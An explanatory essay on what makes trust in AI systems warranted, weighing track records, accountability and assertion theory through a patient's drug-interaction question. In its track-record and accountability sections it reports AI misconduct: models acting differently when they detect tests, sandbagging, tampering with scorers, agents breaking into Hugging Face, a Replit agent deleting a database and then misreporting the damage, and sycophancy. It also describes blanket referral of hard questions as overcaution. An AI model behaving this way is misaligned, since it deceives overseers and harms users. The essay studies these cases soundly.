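# What makes trust in an AI system warranted: track record, accountability, costly signals or mutual vulnerability

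## What it means for trust in an AI system to be warranted

Trust in an AI system is warranted when the system deserves it, but philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about what deserving it would take. The question arises even in ordinary uses of AI. Suppose a person who takes one medicine every day asks a chatbot, a conversational program built on a large language model, whether she can safely add a second, and it answers yes. She cannot check the pharmacology herself. She may become seriously ill if she trusts a wrong answer, or miss a treatment that would help her if she ignores a correct one.

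She might act because the chatbot has answered her well before, because the company that runs it may have to pay if she comes to harm, or only because the answer is fluent and the screen is well designed. Most people would call the last a poor reason, but explaining why it is poor, and what a good reason would look like, requires distinctions that philosophers first drew for trust between people.

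### Trust and reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier noted a "strange silence" about trust in moral philosophy. Her distinction between trusting people and merely relying on them still organises the debate. Suppose customers learn that somebody has deliberately poisoned food at their local shop. They may keep shopping there because they have nowhere else to buy food, relying on new security guards to frighten poisoners off and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful. This is mere reliance, whereas trust, for Baier, is reliance on another's good will. The customers may also trust the shopkeeper if they think he would rather not see them harmed, and Baier accepts that people often combine the two attitudes.

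Trust differs from mere reliance in that someone who trusts can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them.

Richard Holton's *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994) emphasizes the truster's attitude. On his account, to trust someone to do something is to rely on them to do it and to be ready to feel betrayed if they don't. Reliance alone doesn't require that readiness, or even certainty. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Holton explains that relying on something means planning around the supposition that it will happen. Our patient could plan her evening around the chatbot being right while having some doubt that it is.

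Other philosophers distinguish trust from reliance differently. Katherine Hawley replaced good will with commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a colleague who misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch, and whose leftovers you always eat. You rely on the colleague, but you have no grievance on a day without leftovers because the colleague never committed to feeding you. You might have one if the two of you had planned to eat together. Zac Cogley holds that feeling betrayed, unlike ordinary disappointment, involves a sense that an important relationship has ruptured.

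Some theorists do not distinguish trust from mere reliance. On what the philosopher Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, to trust someone is to rely on them because you judge the risk to be low, whatever their motive. People sometimes use the word this way in everyday speech too. Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, describes a predictive sense of trust, in which a man who arrives at work without his keys trusts that a colleague will let him in because she always comes early. He relies on her and believes that she will be there, but he has no ground for feeling betrayed if she is late.

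Whether the patient trusts the chatbot or only relies on it therefore depends partly on which account one adopts. She relies on it if she swallows both tablets. She trusts it in Faulkner's predictive sense if she also believes the answer. On Baier's account she trusts it only if she is counting on its good will, and on Hawley's only if she takes it to have made a commitment. On Holton's account it depends on whether she would feel betrayed if it let her down, as some chatbot users may well feel, sensibly or not. Philosophers dispute whether an AI system can be trusted in these richer senses. Whether her decision is called reliance or trust, she still has to make it, and she can make it well or badly.

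### When trust is warranted

Trust is an attitude held by the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted and includes, at a minimum, competence at the task. Either can exist without the other. A patient may trust a chatbot that gives very poor advice about drug interactions, and her more suspicious neighbour may ignore one that gives excellent advice.

Philosophers ordinarily use "warranted" to cover several ways in which trust can be appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is justified, for instance because it rests on good evidence, from trust that is well-grounded because its object is trustworthy. Trust can be one without the other, since a person can have good evidence for trusting an untrustworthy party or trust a trustworthy one on a careless guess.

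In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientists Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) offer a stricter definition, made for AI. They use the word "contract" for whatever the user trusts the system to do, whether explicit or implied. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A user's trust in the model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, meaning that changing the model's ability to keep the contract could, at least in theory, change her trust. If no such change could affect her trust, it is unwarranted, even if the model is very good.

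Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a handsome interface. A generous development budget tends to buy both a good interface and a good model, so the interface is a fair predictor of the model's quality, but it does not cause that quality. If the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, the user would trust it just as much. They accept the odd-sounding consequence that her trust is unwarranted even if the model is in fact trustworthy and never disappoints her, because she is relying on luck and has no protection if the model turns out to be bad.

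The definition can be applied in an experiment. Researchers measure how much people trust the system, change how trustworthy it really is, and then measure their trust again. They can handicap the system, improve it or replace it with an oracle that is always right. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. In the medicines example, researchers would replace the chatbot's model with one that misses dangerous combinations but writes in the same assured style. If the patient's confidence came from the style, the patient would trust the chatbot as much as before.

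Something like the middle step can happen without an experimenter. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* describes a comparison in which researchers gave GPT-5 the medication lists of intensive-care patients, in September 2025, and asked it to report major or contraindicated interactions. They used one fixed prompt and set the model to vary its answers as little as possible, but they could not find out its exact internal identifier or whether the provider had revised the model under the same product name. If researchers trying to hold the system constant could not find this out, a patient at home certainly cannot. Her trust can respond to a change in the model only if she learns of the change through her own experience, a warning, a published test or a pharmacist.

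The causal definition also fits poorly here with the older idea of justification. Suppose she relies on a careful, recent and favourable evaluation of the chatbot, and the following week the provider changes the model for the worse. She has done nothing unreasonable, but her trust no longer reflects what the model can do, and it would not change if someone ran the three-step experiment that week. Her trust has lost its warrant through no fault of hers. It seems best to require both that the system's trustworthiness justifies the trust and that the trust would change if the trustworthiness did. Trust can meet the second requirement to a greater or lesser degree, and only after some delay, since even a very alert user learns of changes late.

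An example from Jacovi and colleagues shows why it matters to name the contract. They imagine a model that chooses between two options and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. A user then learns from an explanation that the model's errors follow a pattern, and that it is right more often on some kinds of cases than on others. Its overall accuracy has not changed, but she can now anticipate when to believe it. They argue that to trust a model's correctness, a user needs access to what separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

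Chatbots that answer questions about medicines show patterns of this sort. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a study of drug-information questions from Thailand, found that ChatGPT correctly answered every question on general product information and adverse effects. All three chatbots did poorly on children's medicines, dietary and herbal supplements, and identifying drugs. Each category had only four questions, so the scores are rough, and newer models may well have other weak spots. Still, if one of the patient's two medicines is a herbal remedy, the chatbot's good answers about ordinary tablets may not carry over, so she needs to ask whether it is trustworthy on herbal remedies in particular.

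Baier reached a similar view about people. She analyses trust as a three-place relation, in which one person trusts another with something the first cares about. The trusted person gets some discretion in looking after that thing and can fail by exceeding it, as when a babysitter decides to paint the nursery purple. A chatbot would exceed its discretion in much the same way if a patient asked it about combining medicines and it told her to stop taking one of them.

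Empirical researchers have since come to agree that trust in AI should follow trustworthiness, an idea they often call calibration, according to the review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023). Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways to reach this goal. A user may follow the system's reasoning and find it sound, or she may rely on its outward behaviour and other people's tests of it. The first is mostly unavailable to the patient, because she doesn't know what good pharmacological reasoning looks like and so has to depend on something outside the answer itself.

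### Three things that "trust requires" can mean

Many researchers outside philosophy use a definition of trust from *Not So Different After All*, a review of work in psychology, sociology, economics and organisational behaviour by the management scholars Rousseau and colleagues (1998). They define trust as a psychological state: "the intention to accept vulnerability based upon positive expectations" of another's intentions or behaviour. This fits the patient, who accepts a risk to her health because she expects the chatbot's answer to be right. The definition applies whether or not a chatbot has intentions, because the expectation can be about behaviour alone.

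The definition makes only the trusting party vulnerable. So does an earlier one by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005) set beside it in *Normal Acts of Irrational Trust*. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Korsgaard says in *Reciprocal Trust* that this way of defining trust is unidirectional, although trust relationships usually run both ways. Anyone who holds that trust requires both parties to be vulnerable is therefore adding a condition, and has to say what kind of condition it is.

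The claim that trust requires a certain feature can mean at least three things. It can mean that the feature is part of what trust is, so that without it the word "trust" does not apply. It can mean that the feature gives the trusted party a reason to behave well. Or it can mean that the feature is evidence that the party will behave well, whatever the cause.

Under Rousseau and colleagues' definition, the patient's exposure to harm is part of her trust in the chatbot. But that exposure gives the chatbot no reason to be careful, and it isn't evidence of whether the answer is correct.

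Suppose the law requires the company to compensate people injured by the chatbot's wrong answers about medicines. The company then has a reason to test its model on drug interactions. That may protect the patient even if she has never heard of the law, in which case the law has given her no evidence. This doesn't show that liability is part of trust, since Baier's shoppers rely on the guards and the shopkeeper's love of profit where they no longer have trust.

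A long run of correct answers is evidence about the model's next answer, but it does not give the model any motive to get that answer right. People also trust strangers whose record they do not know, as Baier points out, when they ask for directions in a foreign city.

The same fact can bear on trust in more than one way. If the company offers compensation when no law requires it, the offer gives the company a reason to take care and may also be evidence that it has confidence in its model. A critic could accept both points and still hold that a patient can trust the chatbot without such an offer. An argument against one reading doesn't refute the others, and much of the disagreement about AI comes from people defending one reading and attacking another.

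The least demanding view is that a good track record on the same kind of task is enough. Others reply that the patient needs somebody accountable, meaning a person or company that must answer for mistakes and bear the consequences. On a view with roots in economics and biology, she should look for costly signals, acts that would be too burdensome for an untrustworthy party. Some writers hold that a chatbot earns trust through friction in the conversation, by disagreeing, refusing or sending her to check the leaflet when that is called for. One could also hold that the system itself must stand to lose something if she comes to harm. The most demanding view requires mutual vulnerability, an exposure that both sides share, though its defenders mean several different things by the phrase. These camps also disagree about whether trust is anything more than well-founded reliance, and about whether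 the patient is trusting the model, the company that made it or the institutions that oversee both.

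## The view that a good track record is enough

The least demanding view is that the patient may act on the chatbot's advice if it has usually been right about questions like hers. She doesn't need to know how it reached the answer, whether anyone would face consequences for a mistake, or whether anyone behind it wishes her well. People already trust thermometers and weather forecasts on this basis.

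### Reliability in place of understanding

Philosophers who defend the view usually begin with reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates it with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes you a good cup today, you can expect another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck and gives you little reason to expect a second.

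Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the theory to computer simulations. A simulation runs through far more steps than a person could inspect, so if scientists had to check every step, they could believe almost no results. Under Durán and Formanek's solution, computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a result when a reliable simulation produced it, and she can establish that reliability without following the computation. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a reliable system gives its user "defeasible reasons" to act on its outputs, which other evidence can override. For example, a warning on the leaflet against combining the two medicines would override the chatbot's yes, however good its record.

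Durán and Formanek count a history of successes and failures as one of four sources of reliability. Another is verification and validation, which means checking that the program correctly solves the underlying equations and that its results match measurements. The other two are expert judgement, which they consider weak on its own, and robustness, meaning agreement between models built in different ways. Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of a flu-like epidemic. One represented individual Italians and the other represented regions linked by travel, and they agreed closely on when infections would peak. The patient could try something similar by asking a second chatbot, but two chatbots trained on much the same text may repeat the same error.

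Durán and Formanek also require more than Goldman's theory does. Under standard reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if nobody has checked the process. The patient would then be justified in believing a reliable chatbot that no one had tested. Durán and Formanek require a researcher who calls a method reliable to give reasons. That seems right here, since the patient may be unable to tell an untested chatbot from a well-tested one.

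Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, define trust in terms of reliance without control, where control means gathering or processing further information about whether the other party is reliable. A person has simple trust in something if she is willing to rely on it without control, and reflective trust if she believes it has properties that make such reliance reasonable. If she has both, her trust is "paradigmatic". In their example, a project manager has paradigmatic trust in a consultant because of his record of good work, provided that she has stopped checking on him for the task at hand. On this account, the patient can have paradigmatic trust in a chatbot that has no good will and has made her no promise.

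Durán no longer offers computational reliabilism as a complete account of trust. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) use it to explain when people may rely on an AI system, and hold that trust needs an "extra factor" such as good will, commitment or responsibility. If they are right, a good record could justify the patient in taking both tablets, but it would not be enough for trust. That would limit the view, but the record would still give her what she needs to decide whether to take them.

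Jacovi and colleagues use the term "extrinsic trust" for trust based on a system's outward behaviour. A patient has this kind of trust in a doctor when she relies on the doctor's long history of correct diagnoses. They add that extrinsic trust in an AI model is essentially trust in the evaluation scheme. A record of 98% accuracy is weak evidence of reliability if whoever compiled it asked easy questions or marked the answers carelessly.

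A track record is also worth little if it measures the wrong thing. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, argue that justified trust depends on both an assistant's competence and its alignment with the user's values and interests. Its developer must also have both the skill and the motivation to build such an assistant. They imagine a user who thinks her assistant books holidays to suit her, when its designers have made it favour airlines and hotels that paid them. The assistant could complete a thousand bookings without a mistake and still put those companies' interests ahead of hers.

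A defender of track records can reply that a track record can cover alignment too. Testers could compare the assistant's choices with the best offers available and would soon find the bias. This is a good reply as long as someone thinks to make the comparison. Manzini and colleagues are less confident that users can find out such things, because developers know far more than users about what an assistant optimises for and how it has been tested.

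### How much a clean record supports

Suppose a chatbot has answered *n* questions about combining medicines, all correctly. If each answer has the same independent probability *p* of being wrong, the probability of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians set this probability equal to 5% and solve for *p*. The answer is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

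Three hundred clean answers therefore support the claim that the chatbot fails less than 1% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 to support "less than 0.1%". The 95% confidence describes the reliability of the method. A chatbot that failed 1% of the time would answer 300 questions without an error slightly less than 5% of the time, so anyone who sees such a run has fair reason to think the rate is lower. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what one had reason to believe beforehand, so it needn't be 95%.

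By this standard, the patient's own experience is very weak evidence that the chatbot is reliable. If it has answered her correctly 20 times, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 14%. At one question a day, she would need most of a year of correct answers to lower that bound to 1%, and more than eight years to lower it to 0.1%. Small published tests have the same limitation. In the Thai study of drug-information questions, ChatGPT answered all four questions in some categories correctly, but a perfect score on four questions is compatible with a failure rate of just over 50%.

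A single failure in 300 answers raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% takes roughly 475 answers in total, with no second failure. Repeated questions also add little evidence. If 200 of the 300 questions were versions of "can I take ibuprofen with paracetamol?", the trials were not independent, and the record provides only as much evidence as far fewer than 300 independent trials.

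Whether a bound of 1% is good enough depends on the stakes. Ferrario and colleagues say that a judgement of trustworthiness should weigh the probability of success, the benefit of success, the harm of failure and the effort of checking. The patient can easily call a pharmacist, and a bad drug interaction could put her in hospital, so she might reasonably want a much longer record than she would for a recipe. The company has to consider the total number of failures, because at a failure rate of 0.1%, a million questions produce about a thousand wrong answers.

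### From past answers to the next one

The calculation treats the next answer as another trial of the same kind. That holds only if the system is the one that produced the record, people use it under the same conditions, somebody noticed its errors, and it behaves the same whether or not anyone is observing it. Jacovi and colleagues list similar conditions for using any data to validate a model. The data must be correctly labelled and represent the cases that matter, those cases must not drift much over time, and the measure must capture what the user is trusting the model to do.

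Whenever a provider updates a chatbot's model, it is in doubt whether the chatbot is still the same system. The researchers who tested GPT-5 on drug interactions could not tell whether the provider had revised it under the same name. Ferrario and colleagues raise this difficulty about their own account. Developers retrain many systems regularly, and some continuously, so the same person may get different results at different times. They suggest that a program that learns can't be as trustworthy as one that doesn't, unless its makers sufficiently control the learning, but they don't take the point further. The difficulty is easier to handle for the simulations Durán and Formanek discuss, because researchers eventually stop changing them.

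Strictly, an update resets *n* to zero. This is too strict when the provider has changed very little, but the old record can't show how much changed. If the patient asks ten questions a month and the model changes monthly, her own experience never brings the bound below about 26%.

A good track record may not carry over to new kinds of question, even if the model stays the same. Durán and Formanek warn that a method that has succeeded in one domain may be unreliable in a completely different one, and Jacovi and colleagues describe a medical classifier that does well on samples like those in its training data but badly on samples with rare features. An average can hide such a weakness. Suppose that 95% of the questions put to a chatbot concern common tablets, on which it fails 0.1% of the time, and the rest concern herbal remedies, on which it fails 15% of the time. Its overall failure rate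 is about 0.85%, so its maker can truthfully advertise a rate below 1%, even though a patient who asks about a herbal remedy such as St John's wort faces a 15% chance of failure.

Philosophers call a version of this the generality problem for reliabilism. Every answer belongs to many classes, such as answers about medicines, answers about herbal remedies and answers about herbal remedies in patients over seventy, and the chatbot may be reliable in one class and unreliable in another. Narrower classes fit the patient better but contain fewer past answers, so a record specific enough to apply to her may be too short to provide much evidence. There is no formula for deciding how narrow the class should be. A pharmacist could say which differences between patients matter, but that would mean relying on expert knowledge as well as the record.

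People also can't count errors they don't notice, and fluent mistakes are easy to miss. Manzini and colleagues point out that conversational systems tend to sound believable even when they are wrong, and that users often lack the knowledge to challenge advice on the tasks where they most need help. If a bad combination of medicines slowly damages the patient's kidneys, she may blame her age and remember the chatbot's answer as a good one.

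If she would notice only one error in ten, 300 apparently clean answers are evidence that the failure rate is below 10%, not below 1%. If she would notice no errors, they are no evidence of a low failure rate.

Explanations don't reliably help her notice errors. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, right or wrong. Kim and colleagues found the same with language models, but people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could spot an inconsistency. Lumbroso adds that an agent that succeeds by winning approval learns what its supervisor will accept, which may differ from what the task requires. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, is one form of this, and it makes the track record look better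 than it is because people seldom look for mistakes in an answer that pleases them.

### When a model can recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. The cars had an excellent test record, and more tests of the same kind would have improved it. An AI model could also build a misleadingly good record if it behaves better when it detects signs that it is being evaluated. Researchers call the ability to detect such signs evaluation awareness.

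Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. They also reported causal evidence that models are less likely to act covertly, for instance by secretly breaking a rule, when they take a situation for a test. A low rate of misconduct in testing may therefore understate the rate in use. The 20.6% is not a rate of misconduct, and it comes from one experimental run, so it can't be read as the figure for the chatbot on the patient's phone.

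Some researchers doubt that this kind of evidence shows as much as it seems to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute two months before those results, compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that people did not intend. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee Nim would learn to converse, but he found from video recordings that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues think that scheming research repeats several of the old mistakes, because it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and describes its findings in overstated language.

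In one study of evaluation awareness, researchers showed models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models answered correctly more often than chance. Summerfield and colleagues object that telling transcripts apart is different from knowing that one is being tested oneself. A program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without detecting whether its own computer is indoors. They also criticise a well-known study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, in which researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. The model did so, but that may show only that models follow instructions.

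Apollo Research and OpenAI avoid part of this criticism by comparing a model at different stages of training and examining what happens when its awareness changes. But they look for awareness in the model's written reasoning, which may be a poor guide to what actually produces its answers.

But the objection to mental language matters less here, because a test record can mislead whether or not the system knows it is being tested. Summerfield and colleagues also retell the story of Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof but was responding to his trainer's breathing. Hans had a good record while his trainer was there, but it would not carry over to his trainer's absence, whatever he knew about being tested. A chatbot's test record likewise misleads the patient if the chatbot responds differently to exam-style questions than to a worried message typed at midnight.

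Testers can also disagree about what the record is. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it got three incompatible estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider them robust. Suppose a model properly completes 50 tasks out of 100, fails 30, and gets through the other 20 by tampering with the program that checks its work. Its success rate is 50% if tampering counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if testers leave those runs out.

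More trials wouldn't solve this problem, and models can interfere with scoring in elaborate ways. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, and METR judged that they seemed to be mainly after information about how the scorer worked. A milder version of the problem arises with questions about medicines. A chatbot that replies "ask your pharmacist" to every difficult question will almost never be wrong, and whether its record is superb or mediocre depends on how the testers count those replies.

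### Repairing the record

Defenders of the view can accept all of this and answer that it calls for better records. A provider could give each version of its model a fixed name and repeat the tests after every change. Pharmacists could review a random sample of real conversations, with separate samples for herbal remedies, children's doses and other subjects where errors are likely. They would catch errors that patients miss, and because the conversations come from ordinary use, they would contain fewer signs of being tests. Each measure adds evidence about how often the chatbot is right, without requiring it to care about the patient or have anything to lose.

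The accounts that the defenders start from already include much of this. Manzini and colleagues ask for evidence from the assistant's design, its developer's practices, and outside bodies such as auditors and regulators, and they want developers to keep monitoring assistants after release. Jacovi and colleagues explain why one kind of test would not be enough. Data from actual use represent real questions best, but nobody controls which questions come up, and the correct answers are often unknown. Test sets have known answers and can focus on a particular weakness, but they represent real use poorly. Experts can also assess a system for people who cannot do it themselves, and most patients have to rely on this.

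Incident reports can reveal a pattern that a random sample would miss, such as a chatbot that repeatedly overlooks the same dangerous combination. But twelve reports of harm are little help in estimating a failure rate, because nobody knows how many other failures went unreported or how many questions people asked.

Repairing trust by monitoring is awkward if trust means relying without monitoring. Ferrario and Loi address this problem in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*. They suggest that the public can trust a doctor who uses an AI system partly because the doctor does not trust the system completely. Similarly, the patient could stop checking the chatbot's answers if pharmacists were checking a good sample of them. She would then also be trusting the pharmacists and whoever publishes their findings.

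Someone who trusts an AI system because of its track record also needs some reason to think that the people who assessed it are reliable. Durán and Formanek accept that the methods used to establish reliability must themselves be reliable, and admit they cannot say where this chain ends. In practice it often ends at an acceptable point, as when people rely on laboratories that test drinking water. But auditors of AI models have short track records of their own, and Manzini and colleagues note that the field has few settled standards and that companies have commercial reasons to present their work favourably. Manzini and colleagues regard documentation of safeguards as a signal of trustworthiness, but not as proof.

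Suppose companies would report errors honestly only if a law threatened to punish them. A defender of this view could support such a law and still deny that liability is part of what warrants the patient's trust. Liability would only help produce an accurate record, and if the same record came about without it, the patient would have just as good a reason to take the tablets.

The view that a good track record is enough is strongest for tasks that recur often, have checkable answers and change slowly. It is much weaker for rare disasters. To support a failure rate below one in a million, testers would need to run a single version about three million times without a failure, under realistic conditions, with someone able to recognise every failure. A provider that replaces its model every few months may never run that many trials, and a patient would then have to find some other reason to trust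 the model's advice or go without it.

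## The view that someone must be accountable

Some writers on AI hold that trust in a chatbot needs accountability similar to that behind trust in a pharmacist. A patient who asks a pharmacist whether she can take two medicines together will usually accept the answer without knowing his track record, partly because he is accountable for it. She can demand an explanation, sue if the advice injures her, or complain to a regulator that can take away his licence. This view is most attractive where a track record is weakest, because the model is new or the failures that matter are rare.

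### Explanations, compensation and lost licences

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on charities and other non-governmental organisations that found 113 conceptions of accountability. Much of the disagreement is about how to combine answerability, liability and sanction. Answerability is the duty to give reasons to someone entitled to ask for them. Liability, as used here, is having to bear the cost of the harm, and sanction is the loss of standing or authority, as when a regulator strikes a pharmacist off.

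Answerability helps people find mistakes. If the pharmacist explains that one medicine slows the breakdown of the other, a colleague can check the claim. A chatbot can also give an explanation, but the explanation may be false. In 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit wiped a customer's database and then told him that he could not restore the data, but he later restored it by hand. Medsker and Virmani (2026) conclude from this in *The accountability vacuum* that investigators need logs made while the system was acting, because the system that caused the harm can also invent the explanation. A chatbot's apology is even less useful. *Beyond bullshit*, a paper on such apologies, holds that an apology matters only when it comes from a moral agent.

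Liability gives a company a reason to take care and reduces what the patient stands to lose. The computer scientist Michael Winikoff emphasised the second effect in *How to make robots that we can trust* (The Conversation), calling recourse, or a way to get compensation, a prerequisite of trust. He argued that no system is perfect and that recourse lets people trust one that sometimes fails.

Suppose the chatbot's advice saves the patient trouble worth 10 but has a 1% chance of causing harm worth 2,000. Her expected loss is 20, which exceeds the benefit, so she should ask someone else. If she were sure to recover 1,500 of the 2,000, her expected loss would fall to 5 and she could reasonably follow the advice, but the chatbot would be no more likely to be right. By the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, her willingness to rely on it wouldn't be warranted trust, because it would depend on the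 compensation and not on the model. Money also can't make up for some harms, such as a ruined kidney.

Winikoff suggested that recourse could come from the courts or insurance, perhaps modelled on New Zealand's accident compensation scheme. He worried that individuals would struggle to sue multinationals. Insurance avoids that problem, but it compensates the patient without giving the company a reason to improve if nobody has to show who was at fault and the company's premiums don't rise. Winikoff also conceded that his prerequisites were "educated guesses" because experiments were lacking.

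Sanctions can protect people in two ways. The threat of losing his licence may make a pharmacist careful, and if he is careless anyway, revoking it protects his later patients. Withdrawing a bad model from the market also protects later users, but the threat of withdrawal does not make the model itself more careful.

### Consequences that miss the model

This last point is central to the most developed recent argument for the view. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) asks what happens when people hand over work to an AI agent, a system that can act through software tools. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, takes his main example from scientific computing. An agent has to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing. It could get the run to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic,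 but either change might hide that the physics had gone wrong.

A human scientist could take the same shortcut, but she knows beforehand that she may damage her reputation or lose access to the machine. That prospect doesn't always stop her, but it affects her decision. The model has no career or standing to protect, and prison can't deter it. Engineers may retrain it or shut it down after an accident, but DeBardeleben regards this as engineering feedback, because it changes an artefact rather than threatening someone who might have acted differently to avoid it. The consequences fall on the laboratory, the vendor and their staff.

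He calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry. Fear of consequences can't restrain the agent, so its training and the controls around it have to. How much trust anyone can claim to have in a system must therefore depend on what it can change and how hard the change would be to undo. Good test results may be enough for a program that only summarises logs, but not for one that can alter a simulation and submit it. Similarly, trusting a chatbot that explains a leaflet requires less assurance than trusting one that can reorder the patient's prescriptions.

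DeBardeleben applies the argument to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's system. He thinks that saying the model "went rogue" puts accountability in the wrong place. OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploits, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed.

DeBardeleben's argument assumes that foreseeable consequences make people behave better, though he doesn't measure by how much. It doesn't assume that people are more reliable than machines, and he takes no position on whether AI systems are conscious. Foreseeable consequences can also make people behave worse. Cranefield and Oren cite work by the political scientists March and Olsen, who found that people who expect to be called to account grow more cautious about change and pay more attention to extraneous factors. A company that feared lawsuits might likewise make its chatbot refer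 every difficult question to a pharmacist, including those the chatbot could have answered well.

Many mistakes are also slips. Nobody decides to misread a label, so fear of punishment can prevent this only by encouraging careful habits beforehand, and training might do much the same for a model. The asymmetry matters more in situations nobody foresaw. A pharmacist who fears for his licence has reason to be careful even in cases his employer never imagined. A company's fear of a lawsuit affects the chatbot's answer only through the tests, training and restrictions the company thought to apply. These may carry over to unforeseen cases, but the patient would need evidence that they do.

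### Whether a chatbot can give its word

Another argument for accountability comes from the assurance theory of testimony. On this theory, a speaker who tells you that it is raining takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, as well as providing evidence about the weather. Her guarantee gives you a reason to believe her. An essay on ChatGPT in The Conversation points out that you could feel let down if she was only guessing, even if it did turn out to be raining, because her guarantee was empty. The essay concludes that ChatGPT can't take responsibility for what it tells people, so they may sometimes rely on it but shouldn't trust it.

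Hawley's commitment account similarly implies that the patient can trust the chatbot's answer only if something has committed itself to the answer being true. Many philosophers think that asserting a claim commits the speaker to its truth, so it matters whether the chatbot's "yes, you can take both" is an assertion or only looks like one.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that chatbots don't assert. An asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, which some fine-tuned models may do. It must also be open to sanction by those it talks to, which means that they keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. People keep track of its credibility and it responds,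 but it has no interests that losing credibility could damage. Butlin and Viebahn say that current chatbots have no such interests either. DeBardeleben's objection also depends on this lack of interests, but it concerns what would make a chatbot act well rather than whether its words are assertions.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find this too simple. Chatbots often defend and explain what they have told people, and retract it when someone shows it to be wrong, as asserters should. Williams and Bayne compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She has some of the abilities that assertion requires and others only in part, so they call what she does "proto-assertion" and think chatbots do something similar. This seems a sensible description, but it offers the patient little assurance, because people may believe a toddler about the zoo without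 taking her to have guaranteed it.

Others would loosen the concept of assertion. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest that existing theories are too closely tied to human speakers, and that a more abstract notion could fit AI. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) adds that critics can call a chatbot's output "quasi-assertion", but that the label alone doesn't show it to be an inhuman form of communication. By contrast, Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that language models can't understand causal relations, so they can't understand other minds, and so they can't assert anything. His conclusion is no more secure than his first premise, which is an empirical claim about systems that change quickly.

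The patient could also learn from the chatbot even if it asserts nothing. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, in which its outputs have meaning only within the fiction. He still thinks people can gain knowledge from this "quasi-testimony", and he compares chatbots with scientific instruments. A defender of track records could accept this, since a reliable instrument is useful even though it gives no assurance, and an assurance from someone who is usually wrong is worth little.

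Perhaps the company gives its word through the chatbot. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to a request made by an eight-year-old whose father has sent her to buy flour. Her father is responsible for the request, even though she makes it. Williams and Bayne object that the father knows what he sent his daughter to ask for, whereas no one at the company chose or approved the sentence that the patient reads.

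In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr raises a related objection. He imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that keeps learning in its owner's home. If the owner orders chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes her an apology. But if Alexa wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it would be odd to blame Amazon, which told her when it sold the device that it would make mistakes while learning. Alexa seems to owe her a true answer but can't be responsible for giving one, and no one else is responsible either. Löhr concludes that we must either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots or admit that we have no language for what they do.

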